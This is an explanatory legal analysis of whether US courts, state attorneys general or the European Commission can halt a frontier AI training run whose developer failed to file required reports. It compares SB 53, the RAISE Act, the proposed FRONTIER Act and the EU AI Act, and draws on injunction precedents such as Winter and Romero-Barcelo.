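# Injunctions and Court-Ordered Halts of Unreported Frontier AI Training Runs

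## Background on training runs, reporting duties and court orders

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose training takes more computation than a legal threshold, which most American laws and bills set at 10^26 operations. A few laws require the developers of such models to file or publish information about themselves, their models or their safety practices. A developer that doesn't usually faces a fine. It is less settled whether the government should also be able to get a court order to stop the model's training or use.

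Suppose a developer long covered by a reporting law starts training a new model on 100,000 chips, planning to run them for 90 days, without making the filing the law requires. The run passes 10^26 operations on about day 29. The responsible agency learns of the run on day 40, with 50 days of training left. Should a court be able to stop the run because a filing is missing?

These facts don't show whether the model is dangerous. If an idle chip costs $2 an hour, halting the cluster would cost the developer $4.8 million a day, or $240 million over the remaining 50 days. If nobody stops the run, the developer will have a finished model on day 90, and the government may still know very little about it.

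### How a training run proceeds

A model of this kind consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. A training run is the continuous computation, usually lasting weeks or months, that sets the weights. They start out random. The chips process a batch of text, the model predicts each next piece of it, and software measures the error in the predictions. The software then calculates which small change to each weight would have reduced the error, makes that change, and moves on to the next batch. A large run repeats this cycle hundreds of thousands of times or more, with all the chips working on the same model and exchanging results throughout.

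The chips work in step, so one broken part can hold up the whole cluster, and in a cluster of 100,000 chips something breaks often. Developers therefore save the state of the run at regular intervals, in copies called checkpoints. Each checkpoint holds the weights at that moment and what else is needed to resume training cleanly, including the running statistics that help determine the next changes to the weights and the run's position in its data.

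A court-ordered pause need not destroy anything, because the developer can save a checkpoint, stop, and resume later from the same point, though it loses time and pays for idle hardware. But a checkpoint is also an unfinished but working model. A copy saved on day 39 can write code or answer questions while the run continues, or after a judge has stopped it.

After the main phase, developers usually train the model further by fine-tuning it on selected examples and by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model's weights according to how it scores on tasks it attempts. The developer's own staff can use the model at any of these stages, and this internal use can continue for months before anyone outside has access. Deployment begins when outsiders get the model. Under California's frontier AI law, whose definitions Counsel Stack reproduces, a developer likewise deploys a frontier model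 when it lets outsiders use, change or copy the model or build it into other software, but not when it gives the model to an outsider mainly for development or evaluation. An order that forbade only deployment would therefore not stop training or internal use.

### How the example passes the threshold

The number of operations in the example comes from multiplication, with each chip assumed to perform 4×10^14 useful operations a second. That is about 40 percent of the rated peak of Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip.

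- 100,000 chips × 4×10^14 operations = 4×10^19 operations per second
- 4×10^19 × 86,400 seconds = 3.456×10^24 operations per day
- 10^26 ÷ 3.456×10^24 ≈ 28.9 days

The run therefore crosses the threshold late on its 29th day. It has used about 1.4×10^26 operations by day 40 and would use about 3.1×10^26 by the end. With chips twice as fast, it would cross the threshold on day 15.

A run also crosses the threshold sooner if it builds on an earlier model, because California's definition adds the operations used in the original run to those used in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A run that built on a model already trained with 8×10^25 operations would cross on day 6. An observer outside the data center could not tell whether a run had crossed.

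The developer's status depends less on the date. In California, a company is a "frontier developer" once it has started training a frontier model for which it has used, or intends to use, that much computation. A company planning a 90-day run of this size can do the calculation above before training starts.

### The reporting duties that exist now

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. *California’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act & More Developments* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Faegre Drinker, describes it as requiring large AI companies to report safety standards and catastrophic risks. Large companies, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk, publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model, and report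 serious safety incidents to the state.

New York's version starts a year later, on January 1, 2027. The amended text of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same thresholds and largely the same duties. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. Large ones must also send the state, normally every three months, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The act also prohibits a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file, a rule directly relevant to the example. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts but does not describe any model. The company must renew it every two years or when the facts change.

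Most of these duties apply to the company, to an incident or to a release. Neither state requires a developer to report the start of a particular training run. If the example took place in New York, the training itself would be unlawful because the disclosure statement was missing.

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to requiring notice of the run itself. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The provider must notify the European Commission without delay, and no later than two weeks after meeting that threshold or learning that the model will meet it. The example run passes 10^25 operations on day 3, so even on the most generous reading, the notice would be due by about day 17, more than three weeks before the agency in the example hears anything.

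The regimes otherwise have much in common. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compared nine frameworks for frontier AI and found four measures in all of them: a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. Illinois recently approved a bill that follows the same pattern and also requires outside evaluation. The regimes differ in scope, and CSIS concluded that the European regime covers more models, more risks and a wider set of harms than any American state law.

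At the federal level there are only bills. The most relevant is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in July 2026 with sponsors from both parties. According to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, it is a stand-alone bill drawn from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act. It would move the filings to the Department of Commerce, under a new Under Secretary for AI Security, and require annual independent audits of large developers. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to retain a licensed outside organization to assess their safety practices continuously.

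The FRONTIER Act, like New York's law, would forbid a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. It would also expressly let the Attorney General sue for an injunction to enforce its reporting section, while the only sanctions New York's law itself lists are money penalties.

Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, called the broader proposal the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged that as written it would do more harm than good because it would override state AI laws. LegiScan's bill-tracking record, *US HB9925* (2026), shows that the House referred the narrower bill to two committees on July 23, 2026, the day it was introduced, and lists no later action. On September 29, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall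 out in Senate* that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election.

### Injunctions, fines and agency halts

An injunction is a court order to do or stop doing something. A company that disobeys is in contempt of court, and the judge can impose fines that grow until it complies or, in an extreme case, jail the people responsible.

Federal courts issue injunctions at three stages of a lawsuit. The first is the temporary restraining order (TRO), which is for emergencies. A judge can issue one without hearing from the other side if sworn facts show that immediate and irreparable harm would occur before that side could be heard. A TRO issued this way lasts at most 14 days, though the judge can extend it once for good cause, or for longer if the other side consents. The second is the preliminary injunction, which requires notice to the other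 side and normally follows a hearing. It lasts until the court decides the case, which can take months or years. The judge bases both orders on a prediction of who will win. A permanent injunction comes only after the government has won. It has no fixed end, but the court can later change or lift it.

A run with 50 days left will probably finish before any final judgment, so the main dispute in the example is whether the court should grant a TRO or a preliminary injunction.

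Each of these orders can require very different things. A judge could order the developer to file the missing report by Friday but let the chips keep running (a filing injunction), or could halt the training or use of the model, perhaps only until the report arrives (a halting injunction). A filing injunction supplies the missing information at almost no cost to a developer that obeys, while under a halting injunction each further day of delay costs $4.8 million.

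A civil penalty is a fine that requires no criminal conviction, and legislatures often set it per day of violation. It penalizes the failure to report but does not stop the developer from training. The amounts can be tiny compared with the cost of the hardware. Under the amended RAISE Act, the state office may, after notice and a hearing, charge $1,000 for each day without a disclosure statement. That comes to $90,000 for the whole 90-day run, less than the cost of leaving the cluster idle for half an hour. A large developer that fails to publish or transmit other required documents faces separate, larger penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

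An agency halt is an official's order that takes effect without a judge's prior approval. To get an injunction, the government must persuade a judge before training stops, whereas a developer under an agency halt must stop training and then persuade a judge to let it resume.

### Dangerous models and undisclosed models

A government might want to stop a model because it is dangerous, or because its developer has not disclosed it. The first ground requires evidence of what the model can do and what might follow, while the second requires evidence that the developer had to file a report and didn't. The agency's own records contain some of the evidence for the second, though the agency may still have to prove how large the run was. Either ground can apply without the other. For example, a developer can file every form on time and still train a model that helps someone build a weapon.

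Most current proposals for stopping AI models are based on danger. Quartz (2026) reported that in June 2026 the AI company Anthropic called on Congress to let the government block or delay deployments that pose catastrophic risks. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a July bill, which followed a cyber incident involving OpenAI, that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. By September, Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI firms and a power to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The FRONTIER Act provides for emergency orders against imminent catastrophic risk, but also for injunctions to enforce its reporting duties.

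CSIS's comparison found that the "kill switch" has lost traction in state bills. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, included full-shutdown obligations for models that exceeded certain risk thresholds, and none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York has anything similar. But the comparison stops in June 2026, and the House bill and the Senate draft came in the next three months. Both bring back shutdown powers and, like SB 1047, tie them to danger.

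The argument for halting a training run because its developer did not report it starts from the purpose of the reports. The findings in New York's amended law describe mandatory disclosures as necessary to give the government and the public timely and accurate information. Without that information, an agency may be unable to tell whether a model is dangerous. If the agency can stop only models it can prove are dangerous, a developer that hides its run, and with it the evidence, is better off than one that reports honestly and invites scrutiny.

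One objection to this is that a halt may be disproportionate, since a missing filing may have little to do with danger. It would be hard to defend an order that idles 100,000 chips until a company names its tertiary point of contact, one of the items in New York's disclosure statement. An order would be easier to defend if the developer had withheld an assessment of the catastrophic risk posed by a model that its staff were already using. The case for a halt therefore depends largely on which report is missing and whether the law makes that report a condition of training.

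## When a missing report gives grounds for a halt

An injunction normally forbids whatever the law forbids. If a statute only requires a developer to file a report, the violation is the failure to file, and the fitting order is a filing injunction. If the statute forbids training until the report is filed, the unreported training is itself unlawful, and a judge has grounds for a halting injunction. Whether anyone could lawfully stop the run in the example on day 40 depends first on which kind of statute the legislature wrote.

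### Two clauses in the FRONTIER Act

Section 4(d) of the U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act requires a developer to publish a transparency report on each new or substantially modified frontier model before or when it deploys the model. The report must give the model's intended uses, the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and the extent to which outsiders took part.

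An agency would want this information on day 40, but the developer doesn't owe the report yet because it hasn't deployed anything. The report still wouldn't be due on day 90, and it might never be due if the developer kept the finished model for its own staff. A court could use subsection (d) to forbid a release until the report is published, but not to stop training, since training without a report doesn't violate the subsection.

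Subsection (k)(1), by contrast, makes a current disclosure statement a condition of training. A large developer must have one on file to "develop, deploy, or operate," so the run itself is unlawful while the statement is missing.

Subsection (j)(2) lets the Attorney General sue for an injunction "ensuring compliance with the provisions of this section". State attorneys general who have opted in to receive certain reports can bring the same suit. "This section" means all of section 4, including subsection (k). A developer can comply with (k) either by filing the statement or by not training, so an order to stop training until it files would ensure compliance in the ordinary sense of the words.

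The developer could argue that subsection (k) sets its own daily fine without mentioning injunctions, and that courts often let a specific remedy displace a general one. That argument looks weak because nothing in (k) makes the fine exclusive. A better argument is that an order to file the report would ensure compliance just as well and do far less damage than a halt. The developer would then accept that the court has the power to halt the run, but give the judge a reason not to use it.

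A halt under subsection (k) would be easy to end, since the federal statement requires much the same company details as New York's. If completing it took four hours, the idle chips would cost the developer about $800,000, and training could resume from the last checkpoint. The government would learn who owns the company and whom to call, but nothing about the model. A halting injunction would matter more against a developer that could not file truthfully, for instance because it was hiding an owner. The bill requires a privately held developer to name everyone who holds 5 percent or more.

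The clause is also too broad in another respect. Subsection (k) makes payment of a fee a condition, so a developer that had filed everything but paid late would be training unlawfully. A judge would be very unlikely to halt a run on 100,000 chips over an unpaid fee, but the text provides the same ground for a halt in that case as it does for a missing statement.

### No notice of the individual run

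Section 4 does not require a developer to tell the government about a particular training run before starting it. The disclosure statement describes the company, which renews it once a year or when the facts change. A developer that filed in January could start the example run in June without filing anything new. The run is unlawful under subsection (k) only if the company never filed a statement or let it lapse.

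The other duties in section 4 would not require the developer to report the run before it ended. The safety framework and the yearly audit concern the company's general practices. Every three months, a large developer must send the Under Secretary for AI Security a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use. If it sent one the day before the run began, the next would be due around day 91, after the run had ended. The developer must also report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, but starting to train a large model is not an incident.

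The framework offers one indirect route to a halt. Section 4 requires a large developer to comply with its published framework, which must explain how the developer tests each model against its risk thresholds and decides whether to use it internally. A developer that had promised to assess its models at set points during training would violate section 4 if it skipped an assessment. The Attorney General could ask a court to order the assessment, and perhaps a pause until it was done. This route is weak because developers write these promises themselves and can revise them, as long as they publish a justification within 30 days of a material change. The Under Secretary sets minimum requirements for frameworks by regulation and might try to add notice of new runs to them. A developer would probably reply that Congress listed the reports it wanted and did not include notice of new runs.

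Section 8 of the bill makes it harder to argue for a halt over a missing filing. Under that section, federal officials can restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through an emergency order from the Secretary of Commerce. An action taken "in whole or in substantial part" for that reason by another route is unenforceable. If the Attorney General sued over a missing disclosure statement and told the judge that the unreported model might be about to cause a disaster, the developer could reply that the suit was in substance an emergency order. To avoid that argument, the government would have to rely on the missing filing alone and leave out the evidence most likely to persuade a judge that a halt was justified.

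Congress could still fix this. In August, Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and cosponsor, wanted a committee to amend the bill in September to add language on containing models. But the House has been slow. On September 17, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven bills had reached the floor.

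### Whether the violation begins before day 29

Subsection (k) forbids developing a "frontier model", which the bill defines as a foundation model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. On day 20 the example run has used about 6.9×10^25 operations, so it is unclear whether there would have been a violation to stop if the agency had learned of the run then.

On a literal reading, there is no violation until late on day 29, because until then no model in the data center has received more than 10^26 operations and nobody is developing a frontier model. An even stricter reading would take "was trained" to mean that training has finished, which puts the violation at day 90. The ban on developing would then cover almost nothing except later fine-tuning, and courts try to avoid interpretations that leave a word in a statute without effect. On a purposive reading, a company that sets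 out to build a frontier model is developing one from the first batch of data, just as a company can be building a bridge before the bridge exists, so the violation begins on day 1.

The California and New York definitions support the purposive reading better than the federal definition in the FRONTIER Act, because they include the words "intends to use". The federal definition covers an entity that has "initiated the training of" a frontier model but omits the words about intention. A defense lawyer would point to that omission, since the drafters borrowed much of the surrounding language from the states.

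Unlike the states' definitions, the federal bill's definition of a foundation model requires that the model be "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce". A half-trained model that nobody has used may not fit, even after day 29. If staff in several states were already writing code with a checkpoint, the government could argue that the company was using the model in commerce. If the weights had only been updated in the training cluster, the government would have to argue that training was itself a use.

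These disputes matter less in the example because the agency learns of the run on day 40, when it is past the threshold on either the literal or the purposive reading. The developer is left with only its two best technical defenses, which are that the model is unfinished and that nobody has used it. If the agency had found out on day 20, it would have needed an order against a violation that had not yet happened. Courts can issue such orders when a violation is close and likely. Section 8 of the bill covers a person who "is about to violate" an emergency order, but section 4 has no equivalent words.

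A new entrant would be in a much better position than the developer in the example because the federal ban, unlike New York's, has a grace period. Under subsection (k), the ban doesn't apply until 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer. If a newcomer qualified on the day it started training, the ban would begin on about day 91, just after the run ended. If it qualified only on crossing the threshold, the grace period would last until about day 119. The federal ban could therefore miss a newcomer's first frontier model entirely, even though the government may know least about that developer.

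### Planning, start, threshold or release

A legislature could attach the duty to any of four moments, and American drafters have tried all four. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the vetoed SB 1047, would have attached it to the start of training. Before beginning to train a covered model, a developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol, publish a redacted copy and send that copy to the state's Attorney General. The developer in the example would have had to do this before day 1, and its protocol would have described how it planned to test the model and when it would shut the model down. SB 1047 covered only models whose computation also cost more than $100 million. At $2 per chip-hour, the example run passes that figure on day 21.

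An early print of New York's RAISE bill required a company to send the state a redacted safety protocol before training only if the planned run would make it a large developer. A company that was already large had to send one only before deployment. The developer in the example had long been covered by the law, so it would not have had to send anything on day 1. But the early print counted a developer's own use of a model as deployment, except for training, evaluation or legal compliance, so the protocol would have been due before staff used the day-39 checkpoint for ordinary work.

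Most drafters have since made reports due when a model is released to outsiders. The transparency reports in the FRONTIER Act and in the California and New York laws are due then, as is the risk summary in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, a bill separate from the one Illinois recently approved. Everyone can easily observe a release, and the developer has test results to report by then. But the model also already exists by then, so a court can only delay its release.

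The federal government once tried to require companies to report training runs at the planning stage. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report ongoing or planned training of models using more than 10^26 operations, and in September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports on runs planned for the next six months. Under that rule, the agency in the example would have known of the run before day 1. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the department never finalized the rule.

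An early trigger depends on what the developer intends, which is harder to prove than how many operations it has run. The Illinois bill tries to address this by directing the state's Attorney General, when updating the definitions, to consider whether a company can tell before training that the law covers it, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Intent is easier to prove for runs as large as the example. A company that has reserved 100,000 chips for 90 days is planning about three times the threshold, and its chips would have to run at less than a third of the assumed speed to stay below it. The hard cases are runs that a developer plans to end at, say, 9×10^25 operations and then decides to extend. For those, a law could require notice as soon as the plan changes.

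### Older laws that tie an activity to a filing

American law already halts some activities because of missing paperwork. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 bars the parties to a large merger from closing the deal until both have filed a notification and a waiting period, usually 30 days, has ended. If a party fails to substantially comply with the filing requirements, 15 U.S.C. 18a(g)(2) allows a federal court to order compliance and grant other equitable relief it finds necessary. The court must also extend the waiting period until the party substantially complies, which keeps the deal from closing. The government doesn't have to show that the merger would harm competition, which is a separate claim under a separate law.

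The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used the clause in March 2005, when the video-rental chain Blockbuster was pursuing a hostile takeover of its rival Hollywood Entertainment. The FTC alleged that Blockbuster had supplied inaccurate pricing data, and asked a court to make it supply accurate data and to extend the waiting period. Blockbuster dropped the bid later that month. But the agencies usually discover a missing filing after the deal has closed, when it is too late to delay it, so they collect a fine instead. Canon and Toshiba paid a total of $5 million in 2019 for using an intermediary company to complete the sale of a medical-equipment business before filing. An agency that finds an unreported run on day 100 would be in much the same position.

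In the example, a rule of this type would stop the run on day 40 until the developer had filed and the government's 30-day waiting period had passed. The waiting period alone would cost $144 million in idle chips. A developer that filed a month before training would avoid this cost if it had other work for the chips.

The Toxic Substances Control Act sets a stricter condition. A company must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before it manufactures a new chemical, and since 2016 it must also wait for the agency to make a finding on the chemical's risk. Under 15 U.S.C. 2616, a federal court can restrain violations, compel any action the act requires, and order a manufacturer to replace or buy back a substance it made unlawfully and distributed. The government can also ask a court to seize the substance. The act also forbids companies to make commercial use of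 a chemical that they knew, or had reason to know, was made without the required notice. No American AI bill discussed here has an equivalent rule for a model trained without a filing.

The EPA settles most missing-notice cases for money. When the government does seek a halt, the outcome can depend on how the law defines the trigger for notice. In December 2022 the Justice Department sued Inhance Technologies, a company that treats plastic containers with fluorine. It alleged that the process created long-lasting chemicals known as PFAS and that Inhance had not given the notice required before a "significant new use". The government asked a federal court in Pennsylvania to stop the process. Inhance was still operating a year later, when the EPA issued its own orders. In March 2024 the federal appeals court in New Orleans threw out those orders, holding that a process the company had used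 for about 40 years was not a new use. A developer could make a similar argument by disputing whether its half-trained model already "was trained" above a threshold.

The injunction clause of the Defense Production Act, 50 U.S.C. 4556, lets the President ask a court to enjoin a violation of the act, or to enforce compliance, when a person has engaged or "is about to engage" in a violation. If the President shows this, the court "shall" grant an order without requiring a bond, although in 1944 the Supreme Court read nearly identical wartime language as leaving judges some discretion. The 2023 reporting order for AI rested on this act, so the clause would have covered a developer that was about to miss a reporting deadline as well as one that had already missed it.

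But the reporting order did not forbid training without a report. The violation would have been the failure to report, so an injunction against it would have ordered the developer to report. The government could have asked for a halt as additional pressure, but it would have been asking the judge to stop lawful activity. Suits under the clause are rare, and none over a missing AI report is known. The 2018 renewal of the act extended the clause only until September 30, 2025, so any suit now would depend on a later extension.

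Under the merger and chemical laws, the notification describes the merger or chemical in question, so a halt keeps the matter open while officials study it. Subsection (k) of the FRONTIER Act differs because the federal disclosure statement describes the developer. Stopping a training run until the statement arrives therefore gives officials no information about the run to study.

The merger law gives the agencies time to decide whether to sue, though it doesn't require them to approve a deal. A notice describing a training run could serve the same purpose if another law let officials act on dangerous models, as section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would. Without such a law, one could object that the pause protects nothing, because a reporting law alone gives officials no decision to make when the pause ends.

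### What the states may ask a court to do

State drafters have moved away from injunctions as they have moved away from duties that begin before training.

| Law or bill | Filing that training depends on | Express injunction clause for the state |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Safety protocol, before training | Yes |
| RAISE bill, early print | Safety protocol, before training, for newcomers only | Yes |
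| SB 53 | None | No |
| RAISE Act as amended | Disclosure statement about the company | No |
| Illinois bill, as introduced | None | No |

SB 1047 would have given the clearest grounds for an injunction halting training. The bill let the Attorney General sue over any violation and obtain "injunctive or declaratory relief" and any other relief the court thought appropriate. It required developers to have a safety protocol in place before training, so a judge could have ordered a developer without one to stop. Developers also had to be able to fully shut down both training and finished models, which would have given them the means to obey such an order. Operators of large computing clusters had to be able to shut down their customers' resources in the same way. The early print of the RAISE Act used the same wording for injunctive and declaratory relief.

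California's SB 53 dropped both elements. Its enforcement section only lets the Attorney General recover civil penalties, and the only injunctions it mentions protect employees from retaliation for reporting a danger. The law also requires no filing before training, so even with an injunction clause it would give no ground for stopping the example run.

New York's amended law keeps the disclosure statement as a condition on training but omits the injunction. A court may still be able to order a halt under other law, because the Legislature added that the article's duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". For example, section 63(12) of the state's Executive Law lets the Attorney General ask a court, on five days' notice, to stop a business from continuing repeated or persistent illegal acts.

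If the example run took place in New York once the law was in force, the Attorney General could argue that each day of training without a statement was another illegal act. An application made on day 40 could reach a judge around day 45. The developer would answer that the legislature set a penalty of $1,000 a day and can't have meant a missing form to lead to a halt costing millions of dollars. No court has decided the question. The law also applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, so it wouldn't cover a run carried out entirely elsewhere until the model was deployed or operating in the state.

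California's Unfair Competition Law gives the Attorney General a comparable general power to seek an injunction against any unlawful business practice, and courts treat a violation of another statute as an unlawful practice. This could help the state force a developer to publish a report that SB 53 requires, but the state could not easily use it to stop a training run, because SB 53 doesn't make training unlawful.

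At least one state has tried to restrict AI development without a frontier-model reporting law of this sort. Florida sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Its demand concerns safeguards rather than a missing report, so it belongs with the attempts to stop models because they are dangerous.

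If it passed, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from enforcing laws that impose new duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing or incident reporting. States could still use general statutes such as New York's section 63(12), but they would have far fewer AI-specific duties to enforce. In exchange, a state attorney general who opted in could seek the federal injunction, after notifying the U.S. Attorney General where feasible. A federal suit over the same violations would put the state's case on hold.

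### What the European Commission may do

The European Union has the earliest notice duty in force but little power to stop training. The two-week notice period under Article 52 of the AI Act can start before a model meets the threshold. According to the act's preamble, developers plan and reserve their computation in advance, so they can know before training is complete that a model will meet it. For a 90-day run on 100,000 chips, the provider would know when it approved the plan, and the notice could be due before day 1. If the provider doesn't report, the Commission may on its own initiative designate the model as one with systemic risk. The designation brings the model under the act's stricter duties but doesn't suspend the run.

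Article 93 contains the stronger measures. Where necessary and appropriate, the Commission may ask a provider to comply with its documentation and representation duties, or to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. It may also ask the provider to restrict the model's market availability, or to withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can do this without first going to court, and it can fine a provider that refuses. The notification duty has applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers, including Article 93, since August 2, 2026.

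All the restrictive measures concern the market. The act also generally excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, so it would be hard to read a power to halt training into Article 93. If the developer in the example planned to sell its model in Europe, the Commission could demand information on day 40, designate the model and later keep it off the European market, but training would continue in the meantime.

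## What the government must prove to get an injunction

Even when a statute makes an unreported run unlawful, an American judge doesn't have to stop it. An injunction is a discretionary remedy, and the government normally has to prove more than a violation to get one. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc* (2008), a dispute over naval sonar, Chief Justice John Roberts restated the test that federal courts apply to preliminary injunctions. The party asking for one must show that:

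- it is likely to win the case;
- it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, meaning harm that a later judgment or payment could not put right;
- the balance of hardships between the two sides favors an order; and
- an order is in the public interest.

Courts apply much the same test to a TRO. To get a permanent injunction, the government must win its case and also meet similar requirements on harm, hardship and the public interest.

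### Statutes that authorize injunctions

Government lawyers have often argued that when Congress has forbidden something and authorized injunctions against it, a judge should enforce the ban without asking again whether the violation does any harm. The Supreme Court has mostly rejected this argument since *Hecht Co. v. Bowles* (1944). A Washington department store had broken wartime price controls thousands of times, and the Emergency Price Control Act provided that an injunction "shall be granted" once the government showed a violation. The trial judge refused to issue an injunction because the store had made its mistakes in good faith and had corrected them. The Supreme Court held that he had the discretion to refuse, because Congress would have spoken more plainly if it had wanted to end judges' long-standing discretion over injunctions.

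*TVA v. Hill* (1978) is the best-known exception. The Tennessee Valley Authority had nearly finished a dam, at a cost of more than $100 million, when biologists found that it would destroy the habitat of the snail darter, a small endangered fish. The Endangered Species Act required federal agencies to ensure that their projects did not jeopardize endangered species. The Court stopped the dam without weighing its cost against the value of the fish, because Congress had already given endangered species priority over such projects.

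The precedent closest to an unreported run is *Weinberger v. Romero-Barcelo* (1982). Navy aircraft had been dropping bombs into the sea during target practice near the Puerto Rican island of Vieques. The bombs counted as pollutants, which federal law forbade discharging without a permit. The trial judge ordered the Navy to apply for a permit but let the training continue because he found that the bombs were not harming the water. An appeals court ordered the Navy to stop until it had the permit. The Supreme Court reversed that order, holding that a judge need not enjoin every violation of a statute. It distinguished the dam case because only an injunction could have made the dam comply with the law, whereas the Navy could comply by getting its permit.

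A developer that trains without a current disclosure statement, which subsection (k) of the FRONTIER Act forbids, would be in much the same position as the Navy. Its training would be unlawful only because a document is missing, and it could comply by filing it. A judge could copy the Vieques order almost exactly by ordering the developer to file within days and letting the run continue. The government's best reply is that the Vieques judge had evidence that the bombs did no harm, while nobody outside the company can yet tell what an unreported model can do.

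In *Amoco Production Co. v. Gambell* (1987), the Supreme Court rejected a presumption of irreparable harm that would have helped the government stop an unreported training run. Two Alaska Native villages sued because the Interior Department had sold offshore oil leases without the evaluation of subsistence hunting and fishing that the villages said the law required. The appeals court presumed irreparable harm from the failure to evaluate. The Supreme Court disagreed, partly because the oil companies had committed about $70 million to exploration, which was unlikely to affect subsistence. But it added that environmental injury is often permanent, so when such injury is sufficiently likely, the balance of harms will usually favor an injunction.

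Some lower courts nonetheless let agencies meet an easier test until the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Starbucks Corp. v. McKinney* in 2024. Starbucks had fired several Memphis employees who were organizing a union. The National Labor Relations Board asked a court to reinstate them during its own proceedings, which can take years. Under the rule in that region, the Board had to show only "reasonable cause" to believe that Starbucks had broken the law, meaning that the Board's legal theory was substantial and not frivolous. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for eight justices, held that the Board had to satisfy the full *Winter* test. Courts must apply that test under any statute that authorizes injunctions unless Congress gives a "clear command" otherwise.

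Under the Starbucks ruling, the government could not rely on a clause that merely authorizes injunctions to avoid proving irreparable harm in a suit over an unreported run. The judge also could not defer to the agency on disputed points, such as whether a half-finished model counts as a frontier model. The Court held that the views agency lawyers present when seeking a preliminary injunction are only a litigating position, and that the judge must resolve hard questions of fact and law independently.

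### Environmental cases about missing documents

No court has decided whether to halt an AI training run over a missing report, but federal judges have been deciding for decades whether to halt projects over missing environmental reports. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA) requires federal agencies to write an environmental impact statement before taking a major action that would significantly affect the environment, but it does not forbid harmful projects. Rieders Travis' *Administrative Law-NEPA-Deference to Administration* reproduces a 2025 opinion in which Justice Brett Kavanaugh described the impact statement as essentially a report.

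In the sonar case, the Navy planned 14 training exercises off southern California. It issued a 293-page environmental assessment instead of a full impact statement, concluding that the exercises would not significantly affect the environment. Conservation groups sued, and lower courts ordered the Navy to shut down its sonar whenever a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards and to reduce its power in certain water conditions. Those courts thought a "possibility" of irreparable harm was enough. The U.S. Supreme Court held that harm must be likely and threw out the two restrictions, mainly because the Navy's need for realistic training outweighed the harm to the plaintiffs. Chief Justice Roberts also pointed out that the groups' legal claim was that the Navy had to write an impact statement, which the trial court could have ordered without restricting the training in the meantime.

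Two passages in the sonar case would help the government. Roberts noted that the Navy had used sonar in those waters for 40 years, so this was not "a new type of activity with completely unknown effects on the environment." He also accepted that NEPA exists partly to prevent people from having to act with little or no information about possible harm. Justice Stephen Breyer went further in a separate opinion, reasoning that when an agency acts without the required statement, much of the harm the law aims to prevent has already happened, because the agency has made its decision uninformed. A frontier model may have abilities that no earlier model had, and an unreported one has no public record of testing. The government could argue that training such a model is the kind of new activity with unknown effects that Roberts distinguished from the Navy's use of sonar.

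In the case that led to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Monsanto Co. v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010), a trial judge found that the Department of Agriculture had unlawfully lifted its controls on a genetically engineered alfalfa after only a short assessment, without writing an environmental impact statement. The plaintiffs didn't ask for a preliminary injunction, and over about two years more than 3,000 farmers planted an estimated 220,000 acres. The judge then cancelled the department's decision and banned nearly all further planting nationwide until the statement was ready.

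The Court reversed the ban by seven votes to one. A NEPA violation creates no presumption in favor of an injunction. Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Determines No Presumption for Injunctive Relief in Environmental Cases* quotes Justice Samuel Alito: "No such thumb on the scales is warranted." Alito also reasoned that the department might have allowed planting on conditions so strict that the plaintiffs' crops faced almost no risk, and that cancelling the department's decision had already made most planting unlawful, so the injunction added little.

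Alito's second reason doesn't apply to an unreported run. Planting the alfalfa required the government's permission, which a court could take away without issuing an injunction. A developer that never filed has no permission to revoke, so a judge can stop the run only by ordering the developer to stop. Alito's point about strict conditions applies better. A judge might let training continue if the developer agreed to let inspectors test its checkpoints. But such conditions have to be enforced, and Justice John Paul Stevens, the lone dissenter, emphasized the trial judge's finding that the department had little ability to monitor or enforce limits on planting. An agency that needed 40 days to discover a run on 100,000 chips may not be able to enforce conditions on it either.

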